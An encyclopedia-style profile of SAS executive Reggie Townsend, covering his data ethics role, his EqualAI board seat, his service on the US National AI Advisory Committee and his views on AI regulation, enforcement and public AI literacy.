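# Reggie Townsend of SAS: views on AI governance and service on the US National AI Advisory Committee

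## Townsend's roles at SAS and EqualAI

Reggie Townsend is an American technology executive who leads work on AI ethics and governance at SAS Institute (SAS), a privately owned analytics and AI software company in Cary, North Carolina. In April 2022 the US Department of Commerce named Townsend to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president. At the end of May Townsend joined the board of EqualAI, a nonprofit that set out to reduce unconscious bias in AI. All three posts concern AI governance, meaning the rules, roles and checks by which a government or organisation decides how people may build and use AI.

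### What SAS sells, and to whom

SAS, founded in 1976, sells software for statistics, data analysis and machine learning. Customers use it to build models from their own records and predict, for example, whether a borrower will repay or whether a card payment is fraudulent. Much of its business is with banks. Jack Thompson, then head of SAS's US financial services business, put the sector at about 44% of the company's worldwide revenue in GrepBeat's *The Download* (2023). Some of the largest US banks and hospitals are customers, according to Axios' *SAS' data ethics chief talks about keeping an ethical eye on AI* (2023), and government agencies also buy the software.

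These customers decide who gets a loan, whose payment goes through and how a hospital treats a patient. A model that helps with such decisions learns from records of earlier ones. If loan officers once treated some applicants unfairly, the model learns that pattern and applies it to every new applicant, quickly and out of sight. Townsend told Axios that SAS will "never strip bias from data because the data comes from humans". On this view, the company can still alert customers to variables in their data that might lead to a biased result.

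In SiliconANGLE's *How SAS champions responsible AI with ethical, transparent innovation* (2025), Townsend described asking who is potentially most vulnerable when a bank makes loan decisions or declines credit because it suspects fraud. SAS wants to counsel the bank on such questions, but they are "decisions that our customers ultimately have to make". So Townsend's team can advise a bank but, short of refusing a sale, cannot veto its decisions.

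SAS's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), an October press release, describes banks moving from AI that informs key credit, treasury and risk decisions to AI that makes them autonomously. According to the headline, banks expect to hand over decisions "even if they can't explain them". SAS sells tools for governing AI, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. Still, a bank that cannot explain why it refused someone credit will struggle to show that the refusal was fair.

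### From cloud services to data ethics

Townsend came to AI governance from the commercial side of the technology industry. In 2026 The Bridgecast, a business podcast, listed Townsend's earlier employers as Motorola, IBM and Sun Microsystems, followed by eleven years at SAS, which puts the move to SAS at about 2015. SAS's biography, *Reggie Townsend*, adds leadership roles in cloud computing, consulting and managed services for health care and life sciences, and studies in engineering, business and leadership at three universities in Illinois. When SAS announced the NAIAC appointment in April 2022, it credited Townsend with more than 20 years in strategic planning, programme management, consulting and business development. It also mentioned seats on the leadership council of the SAS Black Initiatives Group and on the company's Diversity and Inclusion Action Board.

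Townsend's career has been in management, with no research posts. He gave his fullest account of his turn to ethics on a panel in Washington in April 2023, transcribed in Brookings' *The Future of AI* (2023). He had taken a casual interest in AI and was partly self-taught. Then colleagues at SAS explained some of the problems with bias, he watched documentaries on the subject, and he had what he called an "oh crap moment". He decided to be "part of the solution" instead of watching from the sidelines.

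Townsend said fear was also behind the decision. As an African-American man, he saw in AI "an opportunity for Jim Crow 3.0". Jim Crow refers to the laws and customs that enforced racial segregation in the American South from the late nineteenth century until the 1960s. Townsend did not explain the number, but the second version is most likely the mass imprisonment of Black Americans, which the legal scholar Michelle Alexander called "the new Jim Crow" in a 2010 book of that name. In a third version, software would sort people by race without any law requiring it, because the data reflect the two earlier periods. Miriam Vogel, EqualAI's chief executive, said on the same panel that lines of code can undo decades of progress, and that the person responsible may not know it.

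Townsend has also written about using data to fight racial violence. *The original data scientist* (Townsend, 2025) is a post about Ida B. Wells, the Black journalist who collected figures on lynching in the Jim Crow era to show what was actually happening. Townsend concluded from her work that technology and data are "an enabler of our values". This is broadly consistent with the Brookings remark, since the same methods can document an injustice or repeat it, depending on the people using them.

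### The Data Ethics Practice

By Townsend's account, SAS formed the Data Ethics Practice many months after that moment. The team oversees the company's own use and sale of AI and advises its staff and customers. Townsend gave no founding date at Brookings, but he was the team's director by April 2022. The following month, SAS put the practice in charge of a new "responsible innovation initiative" and described the practice as a team drawn from several departments that works with research and development.

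The practice works from six principles, which SAS's *Responsible Innovation* defines in a line each:

| Principle | What SAS undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| Human centricity | Promote people's well-being, agency and equity |
| Inclusivity | Make technology accessible and include diverse perspectives |
| Transparency | Be open about intended use, risks and how decisions come about |
| Privacy and security | Protect the use of an individual's data |
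| Robustness | Operate reliably and safely, and manage risks over a system's whole life |
| Accountability | Look for adverse impacts in advance and reduce them |

In a May 2023 BigDATAwire interview, *Reggie Townsend Unpacks the SAS Approach to Responsible AI*, Townsend conceded that much of the wording on this list is common elsewhere, but argued that companies differ in how they act on it. He gives human centricity the most weight. He told SiliconANGLE that the team turns to it for hard decisions, such as whether to deploy a capability in a certain part of the world or sell to a certain kind of customer for a certain purpose.

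Townsend described the team's remit there as "everything from what we buy to what we sell as it relates to AI". On the buying side, this includes tools that SAS employees want for their own work. At the company's 2025 conference, Townsend mentioned a recent staff request to use ChatGPT for planning customer accounts, according to ITPro's *Public trust has become the new currency for AI innovation*. On the selling side, an oversight function advises SAS's leadership on sales, consulting and product development. Because its role is advisory, the company's executives have the final word. SiliconANGLE reported no example of a sale that the team had stopped, so it is hard to tell from the outside how often the principles cost SAS business.

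Training is the part Townsend has described most concretely. The course for all SAS employees starts with the principles, then puts people in situations where these conflict with the job. In one exercise he described to BigDATAwire, employees consider what they would disclose about a capability during a sales conversation, and their reasons for disclosing it or keeping quiet. The aim is for staff to recognise an ethical risk at or near the moment it comes up. By 2026 the team had added what Townsend called "plays", which are guides to responsible use for developers bringing AI into the development cycle, marketers generating content and human resources departments recruiting staff. In CIO&Leader's *AI Governance Is Not a Policy Exercise. It Is a Leadership Test*, he doubted that any organisation had fully put responsible AI into operation, and said SAS was still in the process of doing so.

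In 2023 SAS moved its Data for Good team from its marketing department into the practice. The team tells stories about data used for human benefit and runs an internal portal where employees can volunteer their skills, for example to help a municipality with citizen services. Townsend has therefore managed both a check on the company's conduct and part of how it presents that conduct to the public.

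Townsend's title has changed along with the job. Axios still called him a director in early March 2023, but by the Brookings panel on 26 April he was vice president of the Data Ethics Practice. AI Magazine's *February 2026 Issue 35* (2026) gave the same title. The newer title, vice president of AI Ethics, Governance and Social Impact, appears in SAS's biography and in the 2026 interviews, so the change probably came around the start of that year. SAS doesn't always use the newer title, though, and called Townsend "Vice President, Data Ethics" in a September 2026 press release.

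The enlarged organisation has five parts, as SAS lists them:

- the original practice, now called the Data & AI Ethics Practice
- AI & Society initiatives
- AI Governance Advisory
- programmes on standards, regulations and "risk intelligence"
- work on accessible and adaptive AI

Advisers in SAS's AI Governance Advisory service look for gaps in a customer's governance and draw up a plan to fill them, according to SAS's *AI governance software you can trust*. With this service, Townsend's organisation took on its own line of business in addition to overseeing everyone else's.

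### EqualAI and Miriam Vogel

EqualAI has worked since 2018 with companies, policymakers, academics and civil society groups. When it announced Townsend's appointment, EqualAI (2022) said its purpose was to reduce unconscious bias in the development and use of AI. Its *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026) instead emphasises helping institutions adopt governance frameworks that "drive innovation and enable broader adoption", and spreading AI literacy, the basic knowledge a person needs to use AI and judge its effects. EqualAI, which companies can pay to join, certifies executives through its Badge Program, trains lawyers, holds workshops for Congress and an annual summit, and publishes checklists.

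Townsend joined EqualAI's board and SAS became its newest corporate member, according to the announcement of 31 May 2022. Townsend had also recently earned the EqualAI badge. Vogel, who welcomed both Townsend and SAS, was then chair of NAIAC, to which the Commerce Department had named Townsend the month before. SAS had mentioned his invitation to join EqualAI's board in its April release announcing the NAIAC appointment.

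So Vogel led two bodies on which Townsend sat, and his employer supported one of them. Nothing in the announcements suggests that either appointment led to the other, and Vogel told the Brookings audience that NAIAC's 26 members served as individuals and did not speak for their employers. EqualAI's *Leadership*, as it stood in late 2025, lists seven directors, four from technology companies: two from LivePerson, one from Salesforce, and Townsend. A fifth, Susan Gonzales, founder of the education nonprofit AIandYou, was also a NAIAC member. Because of these overlaps, the same ideas in documents from SAS, EqualAI and the committee should not count as three independent endorsements.

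EqualAI expected Townsend to bring technical expertise and his experience of setting up a framework inside SAS to its board, and to help expand its programmes. There is little public record of what he has done there. The best candidate for work he contributed to is a 32-page report on responsible AI governance from October 2023, which grew out of seven Badge Program meetings, according to *EqualAI Releases a Report Containing Six Pillars of Responsible AI Use*. Crouse (2023) reports in *EqualAI Releases 11 Principles for Responsible AI Governance* that executives from SAS and eight other companies, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind and PepsiCo, co-wrote it. The report recommends that one senior executive answer for AI governance, that humans keep the power to intervene, and that companies reward employees for spotting harms. Neither article names Townsend, so the contribution can be credited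 only to SAS. Axios' *Practical steps for companies to do AI right* (2023) was lukewarm about the need for the report, counting more than 40 other frameworks, organisations and policy papers in the field and suggesting that it might "simply add to the clutter".

The record of the summit has a similar gap. *Steps Toward AI Governance* (Yeung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records the proceedings of the 2024 meeting, which the research institute RAND cosponsored. Its seven authors include Vogel but not Townsend. Townsend's seat is easier to confirm, because both SAS, in its biography as of mid-2026, and The Bridgecast describe it as current.

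SAS also credits Townsend with advising government leaders around the world, but gives no names or dates. The one appearance on record outside NAIAC was on 1 November 2023, when Townsend submitted a statement to the AI Insight Forum, a series of sessions on AI policy that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organised for senators. In *Written Statement of Reggie Townsend*, Townsend (2023) pointed to health care, public safety and banking, all areas where SAS does business, as areas where AI already posed real risks.

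### NIST and "trustworthy AI"

Much of the vocabulary that Townsend, EqualAI and NAIAC share comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the US Commerce Department. In January 2023 NIST issued its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on finding and managing the risks of AI. Under the framework, a trustworthy system first of all does its intended job and does it consistently. It should also be safe, withstand attacks and failures, and protect privacy. People should be able to find out how it reaches its results and who answers for them, and its makers should treat people fairly by managing harmful bias. Managing bias is a more modest goal than eliminating it, which fits Townsend's view that nobody can remove bias from data altogether.

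SAS's six principles, adopted the year before, cover most of the same topics. The clearest difference is validity, meaning whether a system does what its makers intend. NIST puts it first, while SAS has no separate principle for it.

The framework sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank with a loan-scoring model would govern it by deciding who is responsible for it and under what rules. It would map the model by writing down its purpose and whom it could hurt. The bank would then measure the model's accuracy and its fairness to different groups, and manage any problems it found by fixing, restricting or withdrawing the model. Vogel told Axios in 2023 that NIST's guidance takes companies much of the way to putting responsible AI into practice, "but not all of the way". EqualAI aims to fill that gap with its own checklists.

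The NIST framework is voluntary, but state legislators have given it some legal force. EqualAI wrote in January 2026 that the Colorado AI Act required certain risk assessments to align with it. California's SB-53 required large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they take account of national and international standards, which include the NIST framework.

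## Work on the National AI Advisory Committee

Congress created NAIAC through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of that year's defence bill. It advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office, a small White House unit that coordinates federal work on AI. NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) lists its thirteen statutory topics, which include American competitiveness, the workforce, legal rights and whether the government is handling ethical and safety issues adequately. The committee can only make recommendations, which no agency has to follow.

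### Selection, ethics rules and drafting

The Commerce Department called for nominations to the committee in September 2021 and received 487 by the October deadline. The law required at least nine members, and the Secretary of Commerce appointed 27, including Townsend, for three-year terms. They first met on 4 May 2022. One member, Zoë Baird, resigned in October 2022 to take a job in the department, leaving 26.

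Members worked unpaid as "special government employees", a status that subjects outside advisers to federal ethics rules. They filed financial disclosures and certified that they were not registered lobbyists or foreign agents. They also had to recuse themselves from discussions and votes on any matter in which they or their employers had a financial interest.

Federal ethics regulations make exceptions to that last rule, letting advisers take part in general policy that affects their employer only as one company among many. Townsend could therefore help write advice on AI risk management, even though SAS sells software for it, but could not have advised on a contract for SAS. Without such exceptions, the rule would have barred much of the committee from its work, since Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and SAS all had executives on it and all stood to gain or lose from federal AI policy.

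Members who mentioned the committee when speaking for themselves had to add that their views were not those of NAIAC, NIST or the Commerce Department. Townsend's interviews from these years are evidence of his own opinions, and the committee's reports show what its members could agree on.

In the first year, the committee had five working groups. Each member joined two, except Vogel, the chair, and James Manyika of Google, the vice chair, who belonged to all five. The groups interviewed experts and drafted text, which the full committee debated and adopted by consensus. NAIAC cautioned that the result did not necessarily represent each member's complete opinion. Crediting a proposal to a particular member would require a draft or a statement from someone involved.

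### Townsend's working groups

Townsend joined two of the committee's groups. Trooper Sanders, head of the nonprofit Benefits Data Trust, chaired the one on the workforce. Yll Bajraktari, who had run the National Security Commission on AI, an earlier federal advisory body, chaired the one on US leadership and competitiveness.

Townsend was not in the group on trustworthy AI, although that subject was the closest to his job at SAS. The group's eleven members included Paula Goldman and Christina Montgomery, who did comparable work at Salesforce and IBM. The report doesn't explain how members ended up in their groups.

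SAS also hosted the committee. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation that submitted comments to the committee, lists a field hearing and the committee's third meeting at SAS in February 2023. In its first report, the committee thanked four people at the company by name. The hosting and the acknowledgements show that Townsend's employer supported the work, but not that it influenced the recommendations.

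### The first report, May 2023

The committee gave the president 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions under four themes: trustworthy AI, research, the workforce and international cooperation. Several of the proposals are in areas assigned to Townsend's two groups.

One recommendation concerned labour-market data. Federal statistics are useful nationally but too slow and too coarse to show how jobs are changing in one region. The committee wanted the Labor Department to produce real-time data detailed enough for state and local decisions, so that a community college, for example, could see demand for a skill falling before its students had paid to learn it. To protect workers' privacy, it recommended applying the Census Bureau's rule, under which officials may use the information only for statistics and may not publish anything that identifies a person or business.

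A second set of proposals dealt with the government's staff. One agency had reported more than 2,000 unfilled digital jobs in 2021, and federal salaries could not compete with private ones. The committee proposed a US Digital Service Academy, modelled on the military academies, with a first class of 500 students who would do five years of public service in return for their education. The idea came from Bajraktari's former commission, and NAIAC added social science and public administration to the curriculum. For existing staff, the committee proposed introductory AI training, similar to Finland's free *Elements of AI* course, that would cover the technology's limits and biases and how to read its output critically.

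The committee also wanted stronger coordination from the White House. For most of its existence, the National AI Initiative Office had operated with the equivalent of three full-time staff on loan from other agencies, and it had been without a director since August 2022. The committee asked for a director and at least six permanent employees. It also proposed a Chief Responsible AI Officer, who would press every agency to apply trustworthy AI principles and would decide which agencies needed their own AI chief.

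The competitiveness group was responsible for studying that office and federal coordination, so these last proposals probably began there. However, the report lists them under trustworthy AI and does not identify who drafted them. Ten of the 26 members added personal statements. Townsend did not, but neither did most of the others, so the lack of a statement is weak evidence of what he thought of the report.

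### The dispute over rights

Four members criticised the report in their statement. Janet Haven led the research institute Data & Society, Liz O'Sullivan ran an AI risk company, Amanda Ballantyne directed the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute, and Frank Pasquale was a law professor. They welcomed many of the recommendations but wanted to base the committee's work on a framework of rights, like the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of October 2022. The report cited the Blueprint, but the four called this "insufficient".

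They wanted a strategy that "prioritizes civil and human rights over corporate concerns". That meant privacy legislation, audits in the public interest with redress for people harmed, and protection for workers hired, monitored and fired by algorithms. They also objected that the report did not address AI in criminal justice, and asked for more public debate in which the committee would show its disagreements.

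The report did call for at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department to enforce civil rights law where AI was involved, and its stated core beliefs closely follow the Blueprint's principles. But most of its recommendations were about offices, budgets, training and voluntary standards. Those can help an agency that already wants to behave well, but they do little for someone whom an AI system has wrongly refused a job or a home. The four therefore had a point about what was missing, though some of it required action by Congress. The committee could urge Congress to act, but advising it was not the committee's main role.

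The committee did respond. By June 2023 it had reorganised into nine groups, one of them on "rights-respecting AI", according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. That month it heard from the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union and other advocacy groups. In October it recommended that agencies define algorithmic discrimination within their own fields and build the technical capacity to enforce the law against it, according to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). A subcommittee on law enforcement, which the founding act had required, also began work. Its members were appointed in April 2023, shortly before the first report came out.

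### Existential risk and AI safety

From mid-2023 the committee met in public almost every month and issued short papers instead of waiting for an annual report. An October 2023 paper addressed the growing debate over existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. The committee stated that arguments about this risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out consideration of AI's benefits.

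The passage is about priorities, not about how likely such a catastrophe is. It is also compatible with working on both kinds of risk, which is roughly what the committee did. In August it had heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who take extreme risks seriously. Findings published in the same month as the statement covered malicious use, systems that circumvent safety measures, and catastrophic risks such as the destabilisation of democracy. In November the committee proposed a pilot system through which developers and users could report harm from AI already in use.

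The committee published findings and recommendations on AI safety in May 2024, according to NIST's *NAIAC* (2025). It had held two panels on the subject that March, one on what "safety" should mean and one on how organisations can put it into practice. The fifteen speakers included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the investigative journalist Julia Angwin.

These documents do not show what Townsend thought of the existential-risk statement or contributed to the safety work. Members shared responsibility for the committee's output but did not necessarily agree with every view in it.

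### The AI literacy proposal, November 2023

*Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* (2023) was the committee's most detailed paper on public knowledge of AI, a subject on which Townsend has also campaigned personally. By its definition, an AI-literate person should notice when a model is in use but doesn't need to be able to build one.

The centrepiece was a national campaign run by government, companies and nonprofits, with priority for students, underrepresented communities and adults whose jobs AI was most likely to displace. The main proposals were:

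- voluntary company funding for courses that do not promote the sponsor's products
- a change to existing federal grants so that local groups could spend them on AI literacy
- a central website and app listing courses and other resources
- an AI Literacy Fund, modelled on the fund that subsidises telephone and internet access, with voluntary contributions or new revenue from Congress
- AI training in professional licensing for doctors, lawyers and social workers, and in union contract negotiations
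- public sessions and educational material through libraries, museums and broadcasters

The paper's survey figures are reasonable evidence that knowledge of AI was low and uneven. Only 30% of respondents could correctly identify common uses of AI. About 15% of Black and 23% of Hispanic Americans were highly aware of AI in daily life, compared with 34% of white and 40% of Asian Americans. About a fifth of households had no internet at home, so the committee also wanted offline teaching.

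Its argument about public fear is weaker. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and the committee suggested that low literacy might be one cause. It also cited research linking better understanding with more positive attitudes, but education or income could explain part of that correlation. Concern also grew while many people were trying chatbots for the first time, so low literacy is at best a partial explanation, and some people may learn more about AI and find good reason to worry.

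The paper's official status is unclear. Its title includes the word "Recommendations," and both NIST's list and the committee's second annual report classify it as a recommendation. But according to its disclaimer, it is a "non-decisional" document that does not represent the views of the full committee. The disclaimer may be left over from an earlier draft.

Many of the links in one published copy of the paper run through an email security service and contain the address of a SAS mailbox, which suggests that someone at the company handled a draft. This is consistent with Townsend having worked on the paper, but doesn't show that he wrote any of it. Susan Gonzales of AIandYou, who was also on the committee, is likely to have championed the idea too.

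It is unclear which working groups Townsend joined after the first year. NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) for 22 February list him among the members and include an update from the education and awareness group on the literacy campaign, but do not place him in that group. NAIAC's *Listening Session Minutes* (2024) for 10 July name six members, not including Townsend, but this was one of three sessions in three days, so missing it would mean little. SiliconANGLE's *National AI Advisory Committee seeks to head off disruption* (2024) reports on a joint interview about the committee that Townsend and Vogel gave in April 2024.

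### How much the White House adopted

President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, less than six months after NAIAC's first report. In a one-page summary of its work, NAIAC said that the order "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations". Its second annual report pairs the committee's proposals with passages from the order, though some pairs match better than others. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

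| First-year proposal | Biden's order | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| A senior AI official in every agency | Required each agency to name a Chief AI Officer | The Trump administration kept the posts |
| A council on all emerging technology, possibly under the vice president | Created a White House council on AI alone | The council lost its legal basis |
| A trial of NIST's risk framework in at least three agencies | Called on several agencies to adopt the framework | The framework stayed in place as voluntary guidance |
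| A national research resource offering computing power and data | Launched a pilot | The pilot continued |

The agency AI officers are the committee's best claim to lasting influence, since a new administration with different priorities chose to keep them. The committee's proposal came first, but that alone does not show that it influenced the White House, which had many other advisers. Some agencies also already had such officials. NAIAC had endorsed the research resource, but a separate federal task force planned it.

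Other items on the list are more doubtful. The committee proposed an academy, but the order offered faster hiring. The list also counts the order's language on civil and workers' rights as a response to the four dissenting members, who had complained that the committee wouldn't adopt their approach. In December 2023 the committee recommended implementing an AI Safety Institute at NIST, and it later noted that the White House had done so. The Commerce Department had already announced the institute on 1 November, so the committee was at most helping to shape an existing decision. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

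The proposals closest to the work of Townsend's two groups did less well than the committee's overall record suggests. The list of successes does not include better labour-market data or the Chief Responsible AI Officer, a single coordinator whose role is not filled by having an officer in each agency. The National AI Initiative Office evidently remained short of staff, because the committee asked for more again in 2025.

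### Advice to the second Trump administration

That request came in a draft report to the new president. NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2025) scheduled a vote on the report for 28 January, eight days after Biden's order was revoked, and FedScoop reported that the committee voted in favour. The draft covers ten areas, including work, education, health, small business and law enforcement. In it, NAIAC asked for full staffing of the initiative office, a national strategy for displaced workers, and a version of NIST's risk framework written for schools.

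The committee tailored its draft to Trump, putting competitiveness first and citing his orders from 2019 and 2020. It again proposed a literacy campaign, with a White House summit and basic training. In 2023 the committee had written at length about informed choice and people's control over their data. The new proposal instead began by calling poor literacy and fear "significant barriers" to widespread adoption. The draft still gave special attention to underrepresented communities.

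It also told Trump that he had signed the committee's founding act on 20 December 2019. He signed the previous year's defence act on that date. He vetoed the bill that created NAIAC, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

On 23 April 2025 Trump signed an executive order on AI education for young people. It set up a White House task force and a national student competition, and promoted teacher training and apprenticeships. Like the committee's proposals, it relied on partnerships with companies and nonprofits and on existing federal grants. But the order was aimed mainly at schools, while the committee had also wanted to reach adults, especially those likely to lose their jobs. The committee had wanted a dedicated fund too, which the order did not create. Many organisations were promoting AI education by then, so the similarities aren't enough to trace the order to NAIAC, let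 alone to Townsend.

### The end of Townsend's term

Townsend's three-year term began in April 2022 and would have expired in April 2025 unless the Secretary of Commerce renewed it. Biographies from 2026 disagree about whether he is still a member, and no public notice confirms a renewal. The safest description of his service is "April 2022 to April 2025", with the end date inferred from the term's length.

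The committee seems to have become inactive. In July 2025, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* said that no meetings were scheduled. That alone does not mean the committee has closed, since an act of Congress established it and its legal existence does not depend on the first members' terms. Without new appointments, though, it would have had no members.

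## Views on law, regulation and public knowledge of AI

Townsend has never published a full account of how governments should regulate AI. His position is scattered across interviews, panels and one statement to the Senate, and some of the interviews took place at SAS's own conferences. In 2023 and 2024 it amounted to this:

1. Rules will never keep ahead of innovation, and a country that values innovation perhaps shouldn't want them to.
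2. Many of the harms AI can do are old ones, and existing law covers them.
3. Lawmakers should therefore work out how that law applies before they write much that is new.
4. They should keep watch, and step in when a technology reaches "a critical mass".

Townsend told Axios in March 2023 that regulators would never "outrun innovation", then asked whether they should even try. A month later at Brookings, he argued for reviewing existing law "before you create a lot of net new". In April 2024 he warned companies that existing law already applied to AI. "It's not like with AI we're lawless here," he told SiliconANGLE, in a segment that SAS sponsored. He thought that opponents of regulation really feared losing permission to "run roughshod", and that they had never had that permission.

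The argument is strongest on discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids banks from refusing credit because of race, whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision. Vogel made the same point at Brookings about disability law and hiring.

### The enforcement question

A data science student in the Brookings audience asked how anyone would enforce such rules and, bluntly, what would prevent more "Facebook genocides". The student presumably meant Myanmar, where UN investigators found that hate speech on Facebook had fed the violence against the Rohingya. Vogel answered that the government should give its enforcement offices enough money and staff. According to Government Technology's *National AI Committee*, the committee's draft report made the same point.

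Townsend answered a follow-up question about whether AI providers or users should be held responsible for disinformation. He said the committee's report didn't address that explicitly, then discussed existing law and public education. He said enforcement would "play a part at some point", but "first you got to start with rules". He asked for "a little bit of grace", because hasty rules could do as much harm as they prevented.

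This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If existing law already covers the harm, only enforcement is missing. The student's example is also a poor fit for existing law, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields American platforms from most liability for what their users post. When another audience member asked about repealing Section 230, Vogel replied that this was a matter for Congress and outside the committee's mandate, and Townsend didn't address the question.

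Enforcement can also weaken while the statute stays the same. In Weldon's *U.S. Seeks Expert Insights on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Townsend described a model that uses ZIP codes to judge creditworthiness in areas where banks had once refused to lend. Such a model need not mention race, so lawyers usually challenge it under "disparate impact", the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it harms one group more than others. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private lawsuits and state enforcement remain, but relying on existing law first now offers less protection in Townsend's example than when he made the argument.

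### Waiting for "a critical mass"

If regulators wait until a technology is widespread, its harms are widespread too. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to control it well, and by the time they do, it is too entrenched to change easily. Townsend has never said how many users make a critical mass. ChatGPT had been public for about three months when he spoke to Axios, and the Brookings moderator said its record adoption took weeks. A watchful regulator who noticed it would have had almost no time to act before it was widespread.

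Townsend himself had given some support to this objection. He told Weldon that automating decisions based on past data or faulty logic can create "a highly scalable, hyper-focused risk".

Townsend has never answered the objection directly, but some of his later remarks partly address it by proposing measures that don't require waiting. In his Senate statement of November 2023, he said that trustworthy AI begins "before the first line of code", and asked the government for simple standards covering a model's training data, makers, purpose and audience. He also proposed model cards, short records of what a model is for and how well it performs, similar to nutrition labels on food.

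SAS would benefit from a federal standard built around the statement's recommendations, though. The statement recommended that standards include "bias detection, explainability, decision auditability, and model monitoring". These are sensible requirements, but in Singh's *The greatest risk with Gen AI isn’t the tech, its misplaced trust*, a later interview, Townsend listed the same four capabilities, in the same order, as features of SAS's platform.

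By July 2026 Townsend had gone further, arguing on the podcast *Scouting for Growth* that people who can foresee a failure have a responsibility to do something about it (machine-made transcript in StationLM's *Making Responsible AI Irresistible*, 2026). Foreseeability is a better rule than critical mass because it depends on what people know about a harm instead of how many people it has already affected. Townsend still thought "just regulate it" was easier to say than to do at the current pace of change.

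### Plug converters and international standards

Townsend, who spent part of 2022 travelling to talk about AI, told the Brookings audience that AI needs "at least loosely coupled standards" because it crosses borders. He compared it with electricity. Travellers may need a converter to use a foreign socket, but they can still plug in and read their email however the country generates its power. He thought either the market or governments could supply the standards for AI.

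The comparison works well for testing and paperwork. A bank that uses one loan model in three countries has to show each regulator that the model is accurate and fair. If the regulators agree on what to measure, the bank can run its tests once and present the results in three formats.

The comparison to a plug converter works less well when countries disagree about what AI may do. A converter changes the shape of the plug but not what the appliance does. The EU bans most software that infers employees' emotions at work, and adapting the banned software to local technical standards wouldn't make it legal there. Engineers can also agree on what a volt is, whereas fairness has several mathematical definitions that often can't all be met at once.

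Townsend wanted cooperation to extend beyond like-minded countries, with "olive branches" to those that do not fully share American values. He did not name the countries or say what limits should apply. Later that year, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which showed that agreement at that level was possible, although the declaration was not binding. Townsend had also noticed that younger nations, having missed out on earlier industrialisation, saw AI as their next chance and were watching the United States.

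They have since seen a retreat. Townsend said on the podcast that American work on an international network had "diminished a touch", and hoped the country would become a "more fervent contributor". Less than two months later, the United States urged the G20 not to regulate AI, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. Townsend's "a touch" therefore seems to have understated the retreat, although a government can oppose regulation and still help write technical standards, which are closer to what he meant by a converter.

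### Forks, sockets and public knowledge

Townsend also uses electricity to explain AI literacy. Few people study electrical engineering, but everyone knows not to stick a fork in a socket. He told BigDATAwire in May 2023 that the public needs the same base level of knowledge about AI, and that companies like SAS should help provide it. At Brookings, he advised people to "start from where you are" and said that artists, mechanics and baristas should learn the basics, then ask what AI might do for or to them.

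The comparison with electricity is right about how much people need to know about AI. It also covers benefits. Townsend pointed out on the podcast that people who understand a little about electricity can see the value of refrigeration and lighting.

The student at Brookings, who had studied electricity, spotted the weakness. Anyone who breaks the rule about forks finds out at once, but someone turned down for a loan by a model may never learn that a model was involved. Susan Gonzales of AIandYou gave the panel the example of a lender's software that counts typing mistakes on an application, which people make more often on a phone. Knowing that such software exists helps an applicant only if the lender discloses using it.

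Wiring codes, circuit breakers and product testing do more than common sense to make sockets safe, and they protect people who know nothing about electricity, including small children. The socket analogy therefore supports regulation as well as education. Townsend seems to accept this, since he called the choice between them "both and" at Brookings and supports rules that require companies to label synthetic media.

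Townsend's reasons for wanting AI literacy have become more political. His Senate statement proposed much the same national campaign as the committee's paper. In it, he hoped that basic knowledge would ease fear and that people could tell AI "done to us" from AI "done for us". By March 2025 he wanted people to know enough to call their political representatives about how to vote, according to University College Dublin's *Responsible AI is everyone’s responsibility* (2025). In SAS's *Reflecting on responsible innovation* (2025), he warned of an "unprecedented concentration of power" in a few technology companies and urged anyone unhappy with their plans for AI to speak up. On the podcast he denied that literacy was about getting people to use AI, whereas the committee's 2025 draft treated low literacy as a barrier to adoption.

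### Vulnerable groups and jobs

One of Townsend's working assumptions, he told Weldon in 2022, was that if developers look after the most vulnerable people first, everyone "upstream will be okay". He thought developers could measure the risk of discrimination and reduce some of it.

Facial recognition fits the assumption well. As Townsend explained in Dublin, a phone that fails to recognise darker skin was probably trained on too narrow a set of faces. Broader training data fix the problem without making the phone worse for anyone else.

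In another, harder Dublin example, customers ask for a navigation app that keeps them to safe routes. If the app steers them around certain neighbourhoods, those areas may never attract investment. Townsend, who grew up on the South Side of Chicago, asked, "Who gets to determine safe?" The interests of the driver and the neighbourhood conflict here, so protecting the more vulnerable one disadvantages the other. Putting the vulnerable first is still defensible, but it has to be defended as a moral priority.

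At Brookings, Townsend said bluntly of jobs that "there will be displacement". He pointed to self-checkout and cash machines, and expected AI to affect knowledge workers as well as service workers. He also expected it to take over tasks more often than whole jobs, as when software developers hand routine testing to an AI assistant. Cash machines are better evidence for this than for displacement. The number of American bank tellers kept rising for decades after the machines arrived, partly because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. But that adjustment was slow, and Townsend thought AI was different because of its speed.

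In November 2025 Townsend attributed most of the recent layoffs to economic pressure, market corrections and changes of strategy, and denied that AI was replacing workers wholesale. He gave no figures to support this. Layoffs are also only part of AI's effect on jobs, since a company can shrink its workforce by not hiring.

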